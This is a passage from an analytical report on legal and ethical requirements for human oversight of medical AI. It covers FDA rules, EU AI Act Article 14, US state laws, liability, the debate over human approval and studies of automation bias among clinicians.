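Whether the AI lists a few options or suggests only one also affects the doctor's part in the decision. On the ten-level automation scale, a list of a few options is level 3 and a single suggestion is level 4. A doctor who sees three antibiotics has to compare them, whereas a doctor who sees one can just agree. Both have the same legal authority to refuse, but the second has to think of alternatives without help.

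Other changes are smaller. The FDA now gives examples of risk scores it will not regulate, and it considers urgency only under the fourth condition. It also recommends that developers put the most relevant information first so that the explanation does not overwhelm the reader.

### Why a prescription normally needs a human prescriber

Device law determines whether a company may sell the software, but it does not license the software to practice medicine. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a pharmacy may dispense a prescription drug only if a practitioner licensed by law to administer it has prescribed it or authorized the refill. The states decide who qualifies. Physicians do, and so do some other professionals, such as nurse practitioners, within limits that vary by state.

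State licensing laws were written for human practitioners. Applicants must complete professional training and pass examinations, and a licensing board can later suspend or revoke their licenses. Software cannot meet these conditions as written, so Utah had to waive some of its rules for the Doctronic pilot. Federal rules are stricter for controlled substances such as opioids. An individual practitioner must issue the prescription for a legitimate medical purpose, in the usual course of professional practice.

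A prescriber can approve several refills at once, so even under ordinary law a person does not have to reconsider the drug each time a patient collects it. The law requires a human decision at the start and again when the authorization runs out.

The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in January 2025, would let an AI qualify as a prescriber if the state authorized it and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorized the software. The bill would combine federal regulation of the product with state regulation of who may prescribe.

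### What Article 14 requires

The European Union regulates the oversight of AI more directly. Its AI Act imposes special duties on "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices. The Act's rule on human oversight, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires that people be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse.

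The provider, the company that develops the system or puts its name on it, must do most of the work. It must build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer (the organization that uses the system, such as a hospital) to carry out, or do both. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting, so a device that acts alone may need different controls from one that only advises.

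The provider must also supply the system in a form that enables the people overseeing it to do the following, as far as appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and watch for unexpected behavior;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

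An AI system that recommends a drug dose could show the doctor which kidney test the calculation used and make it easy to enter a different dose. Stopping safely requires more thought when a patient depends on the machine. A stop button on an automated insulin system could return the pump to a preset rate and alert the user, but it should not simply cut off the insulin.

Article 14 does not require a person to approve each medical decision, such as a cancer diagnosis. The power to override or reverse an output is compatible with a human-on-the-loop design, in which the system acts first. The article does require case-by-case confirmation for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control.

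The article also requires little on automation bias. The provider must enable overseers to "remain aware" of it, especially when the system gives information or recommendations for human decisions. A lenient regulator might accept a warning in the training material, even if doctors continued to accept nearly everything on the screen. A stricter one could demand more, such as tests with deliberately planted errors, under the broader requirement that people can oversee the system "effectively". The article doesn't specify how many errors a reviewer must catch.

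Article 26 separately requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A hospital could not meet this requirement by assigning a junior employee who has no power to act.

### When it will apply to medical devices

The EU AI Act's high-risk rules for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, apply from August 2, 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The original law would have applied in full by August 2027. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) delayed the rules because technical standards and the national bodies needed to assess compliance were not ready. The European Parliament adopted the amendment by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

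Under the European Commission's guidance *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), a medical device with AI in it will be covered only if it meets two conditions. As GMP Publishing summarizes them, the AI must be the medical device itself or a safety component of one, and device law must require a notified body to assess the device. Arthur Cox's *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance* concludes that the 2028 date covers most AI-enabled medical devices.

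The European category is wider than the American one in one respect. Current EU device law generally places software that informs diagnosis or treatment decisions in a class that a notified body must assess. A program that suggests treatments might escape device regulation by the FDA partly because it explains its reasons well, but still be a high-risk system in Europe, where such an explanation is part of what the developer must provide.

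Older systems may be exempt from Article 14 for longer. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a provider that has lawfully put at least one unit of a model on the market before the deadline may keep selling that model without meeting the new obligations, unless its design changes significantly. A hospital could therefore buy a diagnostic system in 2029 that was never designed to meet Article 14. The exemption may also discourage providers from making major improvements to old products, since the full requirements would then apply.

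The arrangement could change again before 2028. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the AI Act where most of the Act's requirements would not apply directly. The Council and Parliament rejected this in May 2026 while negotiating the AI amendment, according to Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences*. But the Commission's wider reform of device law is still under negotiation. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that Parliament's health committee kept most of the original proposal. The full Parliament is due to vote in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

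Under the adopted amendment, the Commission can still limit particular AI Act duties where product law already gives equivalent protection. It could use this power to avoid duplicate paperwork. Before limiting the human oversight duties, it would have to identify rules in device law that protect patients as well as Article 14 does.

### Decisions that states reserve for people

Some American states instead reserve specific decisions for licensed professionals. California's law covers health insurers, which often require doctors to get approval before providing a treatment. The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) allows only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues to deny or modify a request on grounds of medical necessity. Senator Josh Becker, who wrote the bill, argued that an algorithm does not fully know a patient's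 history and needs, according to the California Senate. The California Medical Association, which represents physicians, supported the bill.

The California law restricts who may decide only when the decision goes against the patient. Staff who are not physicians may approve a request, and an insurer can use software to speed up approvals. This makes sense for insurance, where a wrong denial may leave a patient untreated and a wrong approval usually costs the insurer money. For prescription renewals, a wrong approval can be more dangerous than a wrong denial, because the patient may keep taking a drug that has become harmful. Copying the California rule into prescribing law would be a mistake, because it would require human review of denials but not of approvals.

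Arizona has a similar law that took effect in July 2026. A medical director must individually review a denial based on medical necessity and use independent medical judgment, without relying solely on recommendations from another source. The limit on reliance matters because, if the law required only a physician's signature, an insurer could comply by having a physician click through hundreds of denials that software had prepared. Proving that a physician relied solely on the software may still be difficult, although records of how long each review took could help.

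An insurer's own documents can also oblige it to have people make coverage decisions. Families of patients sued UnitedHealth over its alleged use of an algorithm to cut off payment for care after hospital stays. In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota allowed their breach-of-contract claims to proceed, partly because the insurance documents said that clinical staff and physicians made the decisions. The ruling did not establish that an algorithm had replaced those staff and physicians.

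Illinois went further in August 2025 with its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act. The law bars AI from making independent therapeutic decisions or conducting therapeutic communication with clients. AI may draft a treatment plan or recommendation only if a licensed professional reviews and approves it. Therapists may still use AI for administrative work such as scheduling. The state can fine violators up to $10,000 for each violation.

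The Illinois law requires a human in the loop when AI is used for a treatment plan, but it bars AI from conducting the therapy conversation, even under a therapist's close monitoring. One practical reason for the difference is that a therapist can correct a written plan before a client sees it, but cannot take back a harmful reply in a live conversation.

Texas has had a broader and looser rule since September 2025. Practitioners may use AI to help with diagnosis within the scope of their license, but they must review the records it creates and tell patients they use it. The rule leaves the clinical decision to the practitioner and does not ban AI from any particular task.

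### Who is liable for a wrong decision

When a patient sues a clinician in the United States, the court usually asks whether the clinician provided the care that a reasonably competent professional would have given in the same situation. Whether the clinician followed or rejected an AI recommendation does not by itself determine liability. A doctor may be liable for accepting an obviously excessive dose without questioning it, or for rejecting a correct warning without a good reason if the rejection caused the injury.

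Few court decisions deal with modern clinical AI, so some of the best evidence comes from experiments with people acting as jurors. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave 2,000 American adults a case in which an AI recommended standard or nonstandard treatment, the physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. When the AI recommended standard treatment, participants judged the physician more favorably for accepting the advice. When it recommended nonstandard treatment, they did not similarly favor a physician who rejected the advice and provided standard care.

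In a later experiment, *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) described to participants a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or lung cancer. In the brain bleed case, about 73% of participants sided with the patient if the AI had found the bleed, compared with 50% if the AI had missed it too. Telling participants the AI's error rates made them less harsh toward a radiologist who had disagreed with it.

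These results suggest that a doctor who overrides an AI takes a legal risk that a doctor without AI does not. If the AI was right, its output becomes evidence that the doctor could have avoided the mistake. This risk could push doctors to accept recommendations they doubt, which would weaken the independent judgment that the FDA's test relies on. The effect may be smaller in real trials because jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate, while participants in these studies read short descriptions.

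Hospitals can be liable for their employees' negligence, and perhaps for choosing or maintaining a system badly. Patients can also sue the developer, which may argue that the clinician made the final decision, but that argument does not always get a case dismissed. In *Lowe v. Cerner* (2022), which did not involve modern AI, a federal appeals court revived a claim over medical ordering software even though a human had placed the order. The plaintiffs argued that the software's design had led to a patient receiving only occasional oxygen checks after surgery, when the surgeon wanted continuous monitoring.

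In Europe, new product liability rules cover products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. They explicitly treat software as a product. A court may presume that a product was defective if technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult for the patient to prove and the patient shows that a defect was likely. These rules make it easier to hold a developer responsible, but a doctor can still be liable for negligence under national law.

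### What each rule demands

| Rule | Must a person approve each case? | Must a person be able to intervene? | Who is responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA decision support exemption | The software must leave the decision to a professional | Yes, by rejecting the advice | The exemption does not assign liability |
| US prescribing law | Yes, though one approval can cover several refills | The prescriber can change or stop treatment | A licensed prescriber |
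| AI Act, Article 14 | No, for medical uses | Yes, by overriding or stopping the system | Provider and deployer have separate duties |
| California's SB 1120 | Only for denials and changes based on medical necessity | The professional makes the decision | A licensed professional makes the denial |
| Illinois's therapy law | Yes, for AI-written treatment plans | Monitoring does not make AI therapy lawful | A licensed professional |

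Complying with one of these rules does not guarantee complying with another. An AI that renews prescriptions by itself while a doctor watches and can stop it could satisfy Article 14, but would still be unlawful in most of the United States without a waiver. A doctor who approves each renewal after a two-second glance would probably meet the formal requirement for a human prescriber, but the brevity of that review could be evidence of negligence if the patient were harmed.

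## What are the arguments for and against requiring a human decision?

Lawmakers want a person in charge of medical decisions for different reasons. A physician who approves a prescription renewal might be there to catch a wrong dose, or so that someone can be held responsible for the decision. A rule that serves one purpose may not serve the other, so people who agree that a human should decide may still disagree about what that human should do.

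### What is the person there to do?

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, list nine jobs that lawmakers may have in mind when they add a person to an automated decision. The three law professors disagree among themselves about how well people and machines decide, and they take no side on human decisions in general. Their complaint is that policymakers rarely say which job they want the person to do. Applied to medicines, their list looks like this:

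| Job | Example | Must the person approve each case? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct errors | A physician notices that a dose is wrong for this patient | Yes, if nobody can tell beforehand which cases are wrong |
| Contain a failure | An operator stops the vial line when a camera breaks | No, the power to stop is enough |
| Give reasons | A clinician explains why the AI refused a renewal | No, but the clinician must understand the decision |
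| Protect dignity | A patient has a person consider their case | Yes, if a human decision matters in itself |
| Be accountable | A Qualified Person signs for a batch | No, someone can answer for a whole system |
| Stand in for the regulator | A signature shows that somebody did something | Only on paper |
| Slow things down | Physicians can approve only so many renewals a day | No, a daily limit would also work |
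| Keep a job | An inspector stays employed beside the machine | No, the inspector need only be present |
| Help people use the system | A pharmacist explains the chatbot's answer | No |

The powers a person needs depend on their role in the decision. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result, but someone who only explains it doesn't need that power. Crootof and colleagues suggest that "mere powerless presence" may be enough if the person's role is to absorb blame.

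They also describe a mistake they call the MABA-MABA trap, after old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A policymaker adds a person because people handle unusual cases well and software handles them badly, but adding the person also changes that person's work. An inspector who used to examine vials now watches a machine examine them, and people are bad at staying alert while they watch.

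### Someone must answer for the result

The philosopher Andreas Matthias gave the argument from responsibility its best-known form in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He starts from the idea that we hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because they can predict and control what it does. He argues that they cannot predict the behavior of a machine that learns, even in principle, so nobody has enough control over it to fairly bear responsibility. He concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept a gap in responsibility.

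Requiring a human decision seems to close the gap in responsibility for AI recommendations. If a physician approves each prescription renewal, a person has made the decision and can answer for it.

The best reply is that people can accept responsibility in advance. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) describes a proposal by Champagne and Tonkens, made in the context of automated warfare, that a person of high enough standing could take responsibility for whatever an autonomous machine does. Some makers of self-driving cars have similarly pledged to take responsibility for accidents. Other philosophers, whom *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) calls deflationists, think existing institutions can handle the remaining uncertainty. Drug manufacturing partly supports this view, since a Qualified Person already signs for hundreds of thousands of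 vials they have never seen.

Matthias's premise that responsibility requires control also counts against careless use of human approval. A physician with ten seconds per case and only the information the software collected doesn't have much control either, so requiring their approval only moves the responsibility gap from the manufacturer to the physician. Matthias's argument is therefore a better reason to name someone who chooses the system, sets its limits and can switch it off than to have someone approve every output.

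How much control each person has is a factual matter, but whether it is fair to blame someone for what they could not predict is a question of values. A company's pledge to pay for any harm its software causes doesn't fully answer that question, because agreeing to pay doesn't put the company at fault.

### Facts the software never had

Software that estimates surgical risk may assume that the hospital can give a blood transfusion if needed. Crootof and colleagues point out that this assumption is reasonable for most patients but wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, or in a clinic that has no blood. A physician who knows this can adjust the estimate.

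This argument supports having a person approve every case if the software sometimes lacks a fact that would change the decision, the reviewer knows that fact, and nobody can tell in advance which cases are affected. If someone could tell, the system could send only those cases to a person.

Crootof and colleagues themselves warn that doctors can easily tailor treatment too much. Every patient is unusual in some way, and a doctor who treats each difference as an exception will sometimes replace a correct decision with a wrong one. Patients with the same condition may also get different treatment for no good reason.

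The second condition often fails too. In the Utah pilot, a Doctronic physician who sees only the pharmacy record and the patient's answers is no more likely than the software to know that a hospital stopped the drug last week. The patient's regular doctor might know but may never hear of the renewal. Matt Pavelle, the company's co-founder, said it leaves patients to tell their doctors, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Doctronic's AI for prescription renewals gets OK from Utah, stirs some debate* (2026). Doctronic does send the renewal to a national medication database that other doctors' record systems can consult.

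The strength of the argument therefore depends on the reviewer's other sources of information. It is fairly strong for a doctor who has just examined the patient, and for a quality manager who knows that the plant changed its supplier in March. It is very weak for vials, because an inspector rarely knows anything about a particular vial that a well-placed camera cannot record. A researcher could measure this by comparing a sample of AI renewals with the patients' full records and counting how often a missing fact mattered and how often the reviewer knew it.

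### One error, thousands of patients

Michigan's unemployment agency once used a system called MIDAS to find fraud. According to Crootof and colleagues, it sent questionnaires to mailboxes that people often didn't check. If people didn't answer, it charged them with fraud and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds, without any human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of these findings were wrong, compared with 44% when a person had reviewed the case.

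The audit doesn't prove that review halved the error rate, because the cases that people reviewed may have differed from the rest. But it shows how far one faulty system can spread harm before anyone stops it. Different doctors tend to make different mistakes, while a single model repeats the same mistake in every hospital that uses it. *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, 2019) uses the term "diagnostic monoculture" for a medical specialty that has standardized on one mechanized approach.

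A repeated error is also easier to find if someone looks at many cases together. Suppose an update to a renewal service causes ten wrong renewals a day. Reviewers who see one case at a time catch six and miss four each day until someone notices the pattern. If an analyst instead compares all the results, notices the pattern after three days and stops the service, 30 patients get a wrong renewal, compared with 32 after eight days of case-by-case review.

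The numbers are invented, and a good service would combine the two methods. Still, the example shows why repeated error is mainly a reason to monitor results and give someone the power to stop the system. The European drug company in Bhandari's account likewise found its tool's error only by comparing sites.

The one advantage of case-by-case approval here is that it is slow, which limits how quickly a bad update can do damage. A daily cap on renewals would have the same effect at a lower cost, and the company could raise the cap as evidence accumulates.

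### Reasons and someone to appeal to

A patient whose renewal the AI refuses will want to know why. Crootof and colleagues explain that people need reasons to accept or contest a decision, and that some models are too complex for even their designers to explain. A human decision-maker can at least listen to the patient and respond.

Some people go further and argue that letting a machine make an important decision about a person is disrespectful in itself, because it reduces the person to their data. In Europe, some regard having a human in the loop as a fundamental right. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky rejects this view as "neo-Luddite" and "anachronistic". Accuracy studies can't settle this disagreement because it is about values.

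The weaker claim is partly empirical. A study by Martin and Waldman, cited by Crootof and colleagues, found that people considered legal decisions less legitimate the more AI was involved, but that it mattered far more whether the data had been gathered for that particular decision. The reasons people give for their decisions can also be misleading. A physician who clicked "approve" because the software recommended it, and later gives the patient a clinical explanation, is rationalizing.

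Most of what patients are owed could be provided after the decision. Someone unhappy with a refusal needs a clinician who will reconsider it and can reverse it. Patients whose renewals were approved need a number to call. Neither group needs a physician to review every request first, unless one accepts the stronger claim that respect for patients requires it.

An appeal isn't worth much if the reviewer only rereads the same screen. European law gives people a right to human intervention in some automated decisions, but Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* points out that there is no guidance on how to judge the quality of that review.

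None of this applies to inspecting a glass vial, because an object can't be treated disrespectfully. The patient who later receives the drug has an interest in its quality, but hardly any in whether a person or a camera inspected the glass.

### Expertise that may not come back

Froomkin and colleagues think malpractice law could push doctors out of diagnosis. Once a machine diagnoses better than the average specialist, a hospital that doesn't use it risks a lawsuit, and so does a doctor who overrules it. Hospitals then need fewer specialists, and fewer young doctors train in the field.

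A change such as a sharper scanner creates a problem, because a model trained on the old images can't be relied on to read the new ones, and experts have to label a large new set. By then, there may not be enough experts left. Engineers could image the same patients with the old and new equipment and use the old model's readings of the old images to label the new ones. This works for photographs of skin, but with CT scans it would expose many patients to extra radiation.

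The problem gets worse if software also chooses the treatment. If it always recommends a drug for a certain cancer, hospitals collect no new data on how well radiation works and may never learn that some patients would have done better with it. Froomkin and colleagues argue that the software might stop improving without anyone knowing, not that it must get worse.

They therefore want the law to define good care as machine learning plus "meaningful" review by a physician. They concede that hospitals would lose much of the expected savings, that some patients might no longer be able to afford the care, and that the proposal has "a whiff of the Luddite". It might also produce too little new data, because the model learns from a review only when the physician rightly overrules it.

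Two replies challenge different steps of the argument. A short comment published by Equitable Growth says that doctors cannot be removed from diagnosis, because they judge afterward whether a diagnosis was correct. In *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, Berz disputes the legal premise. She argues that doctors have a duty to rely on AI only if their institution has endorsed it and they have enough information about it to make an informed judgment, so better average accuracy alone would not create the duty.

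Even if the prediction is right, having physicians review every case may be a poor way to preserve their expertise. A physician who sees the AI's answer first is not making an independent diagnosis, and may lose some skill despite reviewing every case. Froomkin and colleagues also considered keeping a smaller reserve of expert radiologists, paid for by a tax on the AI, to check its accuracy and create new training data. They found the idea attractive but thought it would be hard to decide how large the group should be and how to train it. A drug plant could do something similar more easily by having a few inspectors examine sample trays without seeing the machine's results. The inspectors would stay in practice and could label pictures when the plant introduces a new product.

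Whether today's patients should pay more, or sometimes get a worse diagnosis, so that future patients have experts to turn to is a value judgment that can't be settled by measuring how quickly skills fade. Because training a specialist takes many years, it makes sense to be careful even without proof that skills will be lost.

### Blame without control

The first argument against requiring a human decision is that it can be unfair to the person who makes it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. Blaming that person protects the designers and the technology's reputation.

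One of her examples is the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident, in which operators shut off emergency cooling pumps and part of the reactor core melted. They believed there was too much water in the system, but a valve had jammed open and was letting water out, and the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators made mistakes, but managers had also ignored a recurring fault, and the designers had left out instruments that would have shown what was happening. Early news reports mainly blamed human error.

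Crootof and colleagues describe a later case, in which the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with another ship in 2017, killing ten sailors. The notice showing which station was steering was so small that neither helmsman realized the wrong station was in control. The US Navy charged the captain with homicide and then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same navigation system.

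A physician hired to approve AI renewals could end up in a similar position. If the software leaves out a kidney problem and the patient is harmed, the physician could be blamed for approving the order. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) warns against such "scapegoating" and argues that many failures in these systems are outside the reviewer's control.

The reply is that this is an objection to bad working conditions. Crootof and colleagues accept that a reviewer can fairly be responsible for a decision if they have the power, information, judgment and time to make it. Lawmakers could also shift liability from the people in the loop to those outside it, as *Humans Outside the Loop* proposes. A head of quality who chose the AI, set its limits and can reject it is in a much stronger position to take responsibility than a contractor who approves whatever appears on the screen.

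This reply seems right, but it makes review more expensive, because a company that wants to hold a physician responsible would have to give the physician the full record and several minutes to read it. A company that can't afford this shouldn't ask the physician to sign.

### Oversight as an excuse for weak tools

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies and found two flaws. First, the policies rely on people to correct algorithms, although the evidence suggests people can't do this well. Second, as a result, the promise of oversight makes faulty tools look acceptable. An agency can answer every criticism of its software by saying a person has the final decision, and when something goes wrong, frontline staff get the blame.

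Green would instead place the burden on institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and show evidence that the planned human oversight works, and the public would then have a chance to review that case. Green still saw problems with human oversight in 2025, when he told the Financial Times that overseers have many cases to get through on tight schedules, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

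One reply to Green is that he studied government algorithms, whereas the reviewers in medicine are trained professionals. Drug manufacturers must also validate their systems, so human review is rarely the only safeguard. This argument is stronger for factories than for clinics. The FDA's exemption for decision support software relies on doctors being able to check the advice, but does not require proof that they do. This is very close to the arrangement Green criticizes.

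Another reply is that a reviewer who catches a third of the errors is better than none, which is true if everything else stays the same. Green's concern is that regulators and buyers accept a worse tool once they know that someone will check it. Suppose a tool must have an error rate below 1% without a reviewer, but may have a rate of 3% with one. If the reviewer catches a third of the errors, the remaining rate is 2%, twice the limit for a tool without a reviewer.

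Whether reviewers catch enough errors is a factual question that research on automation bias can help answer. Green's argument shows that a regulator should not relax its demands on the software because a person will review its output, when nobody has tested how well that person catches errors. It doesn't rule out having a person approve individual cases.

### Harm from waiting

Requiring a human decision takes time, and some patients go without treatment while they wait. Pavelle told Managed Healthcare Executive that many of Doctronic's early users had run out of medication and waited days for a refill. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a US health agency, estimates that when patients don't take their drugs as prescribed, it leads to more than $100 billion a year in avoidable medical costs. Pavelle says that about 30% of this comes from people who can't get a prescription renewed,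 and that poor, rural and older Americans suffer most.

Pavelle sells the product, so his 30% figure needs independent evidence. Whether or not the figure is right, a person who stops a blood-pressure drug for two weeks faces some risk. A rule based only on the harm AI does leaves out that risk.

The Utah Academy of Family Physicians has "significant concerns" about the pilot and says human involvement is still necessary. Robert Steinbrook of the consumer group Public Citizen calls the program "a dangerous first step toward more autonomous medical practice." Lance Downing, a physician at Stanford, doesn't consider renewals a particularly risky task for AI and welcomes anything that keeps people on their medicines. He worries more that patients on Medicaid, the US program for people with low incomes, will get the chatbot while wealthier patients keep their doctors.

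A better reply is that the wait comes mostly from a shortage of appointments. A physician on duty to review renewals might clear one in a few minutes, which would give the patient a quick decision that a human still makes. Where no physician is available, the AI could approve a week's supply while the request waits for review. This wouldn't suit every drug, since a week on the wrong blood thinner can be fatal.

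In a factory, how much delay a required human decision causes depends on the decision. A Qualified Person's final review adds little delay if the batch is already waiting for laboratory results. Having inspectors confirm every vial would add hundreds of hours of work per batch, and those hours could matter to patients during a shortage.

Better data could show how many people are harmed by delay and how many by unreviewed mistakes, but it would not settle how to weigh one harm against the other. Many people think it is worse for a system to give a patient the wrong drug than to leave the patient without the right one, even if the injuries are equally serious.

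### How much review is worth paying for

Health Law Advisor points out that the FDA's demand for review of "any output" directly affects the efficiency AI can offer. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) argues more generally that keeping control over a machine can undermine the benefits of automation.

The remaining benefit depends on how easy the output is to check. If software drafts a cleaning procedure, an expert can read it much faster than they could write it. Omissions are harder to catch, as they were at Purolea. If software summarizes 400 pages of batch records and reports no problems, the expert can confirm this only by reading all 400 pages.

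The reasoning behind the lawyers' proposal, that review should shrink as a tool's validated reliability grows, can be written as an inequality. Reviewing a case is worthwhile if

*p × c × H > R + (1 − p) × w × D*

where *p* is the chance that the AI is wrong, *c* is the chance that the reviewer catches the error, and *H* is the harm the error would do. On the other side, *R* is the cost of the review, *w* is the chance that the reviewer rejects a correct output, and *D* is the harm from that.

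Suppose an AI makes one wrong renewal in 1,000 and physicians catch half of them. Physicians must review 2,000 renewals to stop one error, which takes about 67 hours at two minutes each. If they also wrongly block one good renewal in 1,000, they will block about two. If the AI improves to one error in 10,000, stopping one error takes 20,000 reviews and 667 hours, and physicians block about 20 good renewals. That much review is not worthwhile for a cholesterol pill, but it could be for a drug whose misuse kills people, because the harm from an error (*H*) is so large.

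The main objection is that reliability on past cases may be a poor guide to reliability on new ones. Drapeau describes validation as a claim about continuity, meaning that test results remain useful only while the system and conditions stay close enough to those in the test. A vendor's update can make them too different. So can a change in the patients, and Froomkin and colleagues warn that the risk of such drift is greatest when it takes years to learn whether a prediction was right. Rare cases are a problem even if nothing changes, because the training data contains few of them.

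A clean record is also weaker evidence than it seems. If 3,000 renewals contain no errors, we can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below one in 1,000. This assumes that future cases resemble past ones and that the reviewers would have caught every error. If they catch only half, the limit rises to one in 500.

These are good reasons to limit the proposal, but not to reject it. Doctors and inspectors also meet cases unlike any they have seen, and people still give weight to their records. Regulators could allow less review for one version of a model, used for one purpose on one kind of patient or product, and restore full review if any of these changes. Random checks would continue in the meantime, because otherwise no one would know whether the reduced review was still justified.

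### What evidence cannot settle

If a large trial showed that an AI renews prescriptions more safely alone than with a physician approving each one, someone who wanted the physician there to catch errors should drop the requirement, but someone who believes that patients deserve a human decision could accept the result and still keep the requirement. Similarly, Crootof and colleagues think a human judge might be worth keeping in criminal sentencing even if an algorithm predicted reoffending more accurately.

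People don't always state which kind of reason they have. Professionals have an interest in keeping their jobs, and Crootof and colleagues observe that they can easily present this as a concern about errors. They find it predictable that the American Medical Association, which represents physicians, prefers the term "augmented intelligence". Saving jobs is a legitimate aim, but patients would be worse off if the protected doctors made care worse. Companies have interests too. Downing told Managed Healthcare Executive that if a renewal platform also sells to insurers, people should ask whether it is designed to improve patients' health or to reduce spending on drugs.

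People also disagree about what to do until there is evidence. Utah let the pilot start and planned to learn from it, while the state's medical licensing board wanted it to stop. Green would require proof that human oversight works before anyone relies on it, and the same requirement could apply to an AI that works alone. The side that has to supply proof will usually lose while there is none, so deciding which side that is can matter as much as the arguments.

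## Do human reviewers catch the AI's mistakes?

Many arguments for human approval assume that a reviewer will notice when the AI is wrong. Researchers have tested this by giving clinicians AI advice that contained errors. The clinicians caught some of the errors, but even very experienced clinicians missed many, and they sometimes rejected correct advice. Both kinds of mistake affect whether a review improves the result.

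### Why people miss errors

Automation bias means following a machine's wrong advice or missing a problem it didn't flag. It arises partly because checking takes effort and rarely finds an error. If software is right 99 times out of 100, a reviewer who accepts everything is also right 99 times out of 100. Andy Greenberg of the consultancy Eliquent Life Sciences, interviewed by O'Connell in *The Human Role In An AI-Dominated Pharma Landscape*, calls complacency a predictable response to such a tool. His colleague Brice Dreamer points out that older systems usually fail visibly, with an alarm or a missing field. A document written by AI can look finished and still be wrong where it matters most.

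People defer to human advisers in much the same way. Sánchez's review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), describes an experiment in which physicians received wrong advice attributed to either an AI or a human expert. The advice harmed their diagnoses to a similar extent in both cases. Some apparent trust in machines is therefore probably a general habit of relying on advice when unsure.

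It is also hard for reviewers to stay attentive when errors are rare. Suppose a physician reviews 50 prescription renewals a day and the AI gets one in 1,000 wrong. The physician will see an error about once every 20 working days, and careful reading will turn up nothing in between. If the physician approves a wrong renewal, they may never find out.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why people are poorly suited to monitoring automated systems. It discusses process plants and aircraft, where designers had automated whatever they could and left operators to watch the machine and take over if it failed. Research on vigilance had already shown that even a motivated person can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. Making the operator keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing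 what they are. For the same reason, a signature at a drug plant doesn't prove that the signer reviewed the record.

Taking over is difficult too. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects repeatedly. Bainbridge observed that this skill fades without use, so an operator who mostly watches will be out of practice in an emergency. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) adds that people need time to switch from monitoring a process to controlling it.

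The point about taking over applies only loosely to a physician reviewing prescriptions, who doesn't have to steady a chemical reactor within seconds. But the physician still has to watch for rare errors, and if the AI handles simple renewals and escalates the rest, the physician gets harder cases and less routine practice.

### Wrong advice on medical images

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) reports the best-known experiment on automation bias in medicine. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) and assign each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested category. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had prepared them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the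 next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct readings when the suggestion was right | Correct readings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the images right when the suggestion was wrong. But the experiment compares right advice with wrong advice, so part of the gap in accuracy may come from the right advice helping. Sánchez warns against applying the numbers to real screening, because the supposed AI was wrong in 30% of the test cases and no patient depended on the answers. In real screening, radiologists might look harder because a patient could have cancer, but they might also be less suspicious of a system that is almost never wrong.

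A smaller study tested whether readers catch cancers that the AI fails to flag. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. According to Sánchez, the readers found a median of 71% of the cancers the AI had missed when they worked without the prompts, but only 39% when they had them. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so this study too is weak evidence of how often the problem occurs in practice. The result matters for vial inspection because a plant that rechecks only the rejected vials relies entirely on the machine to find defects in the others.

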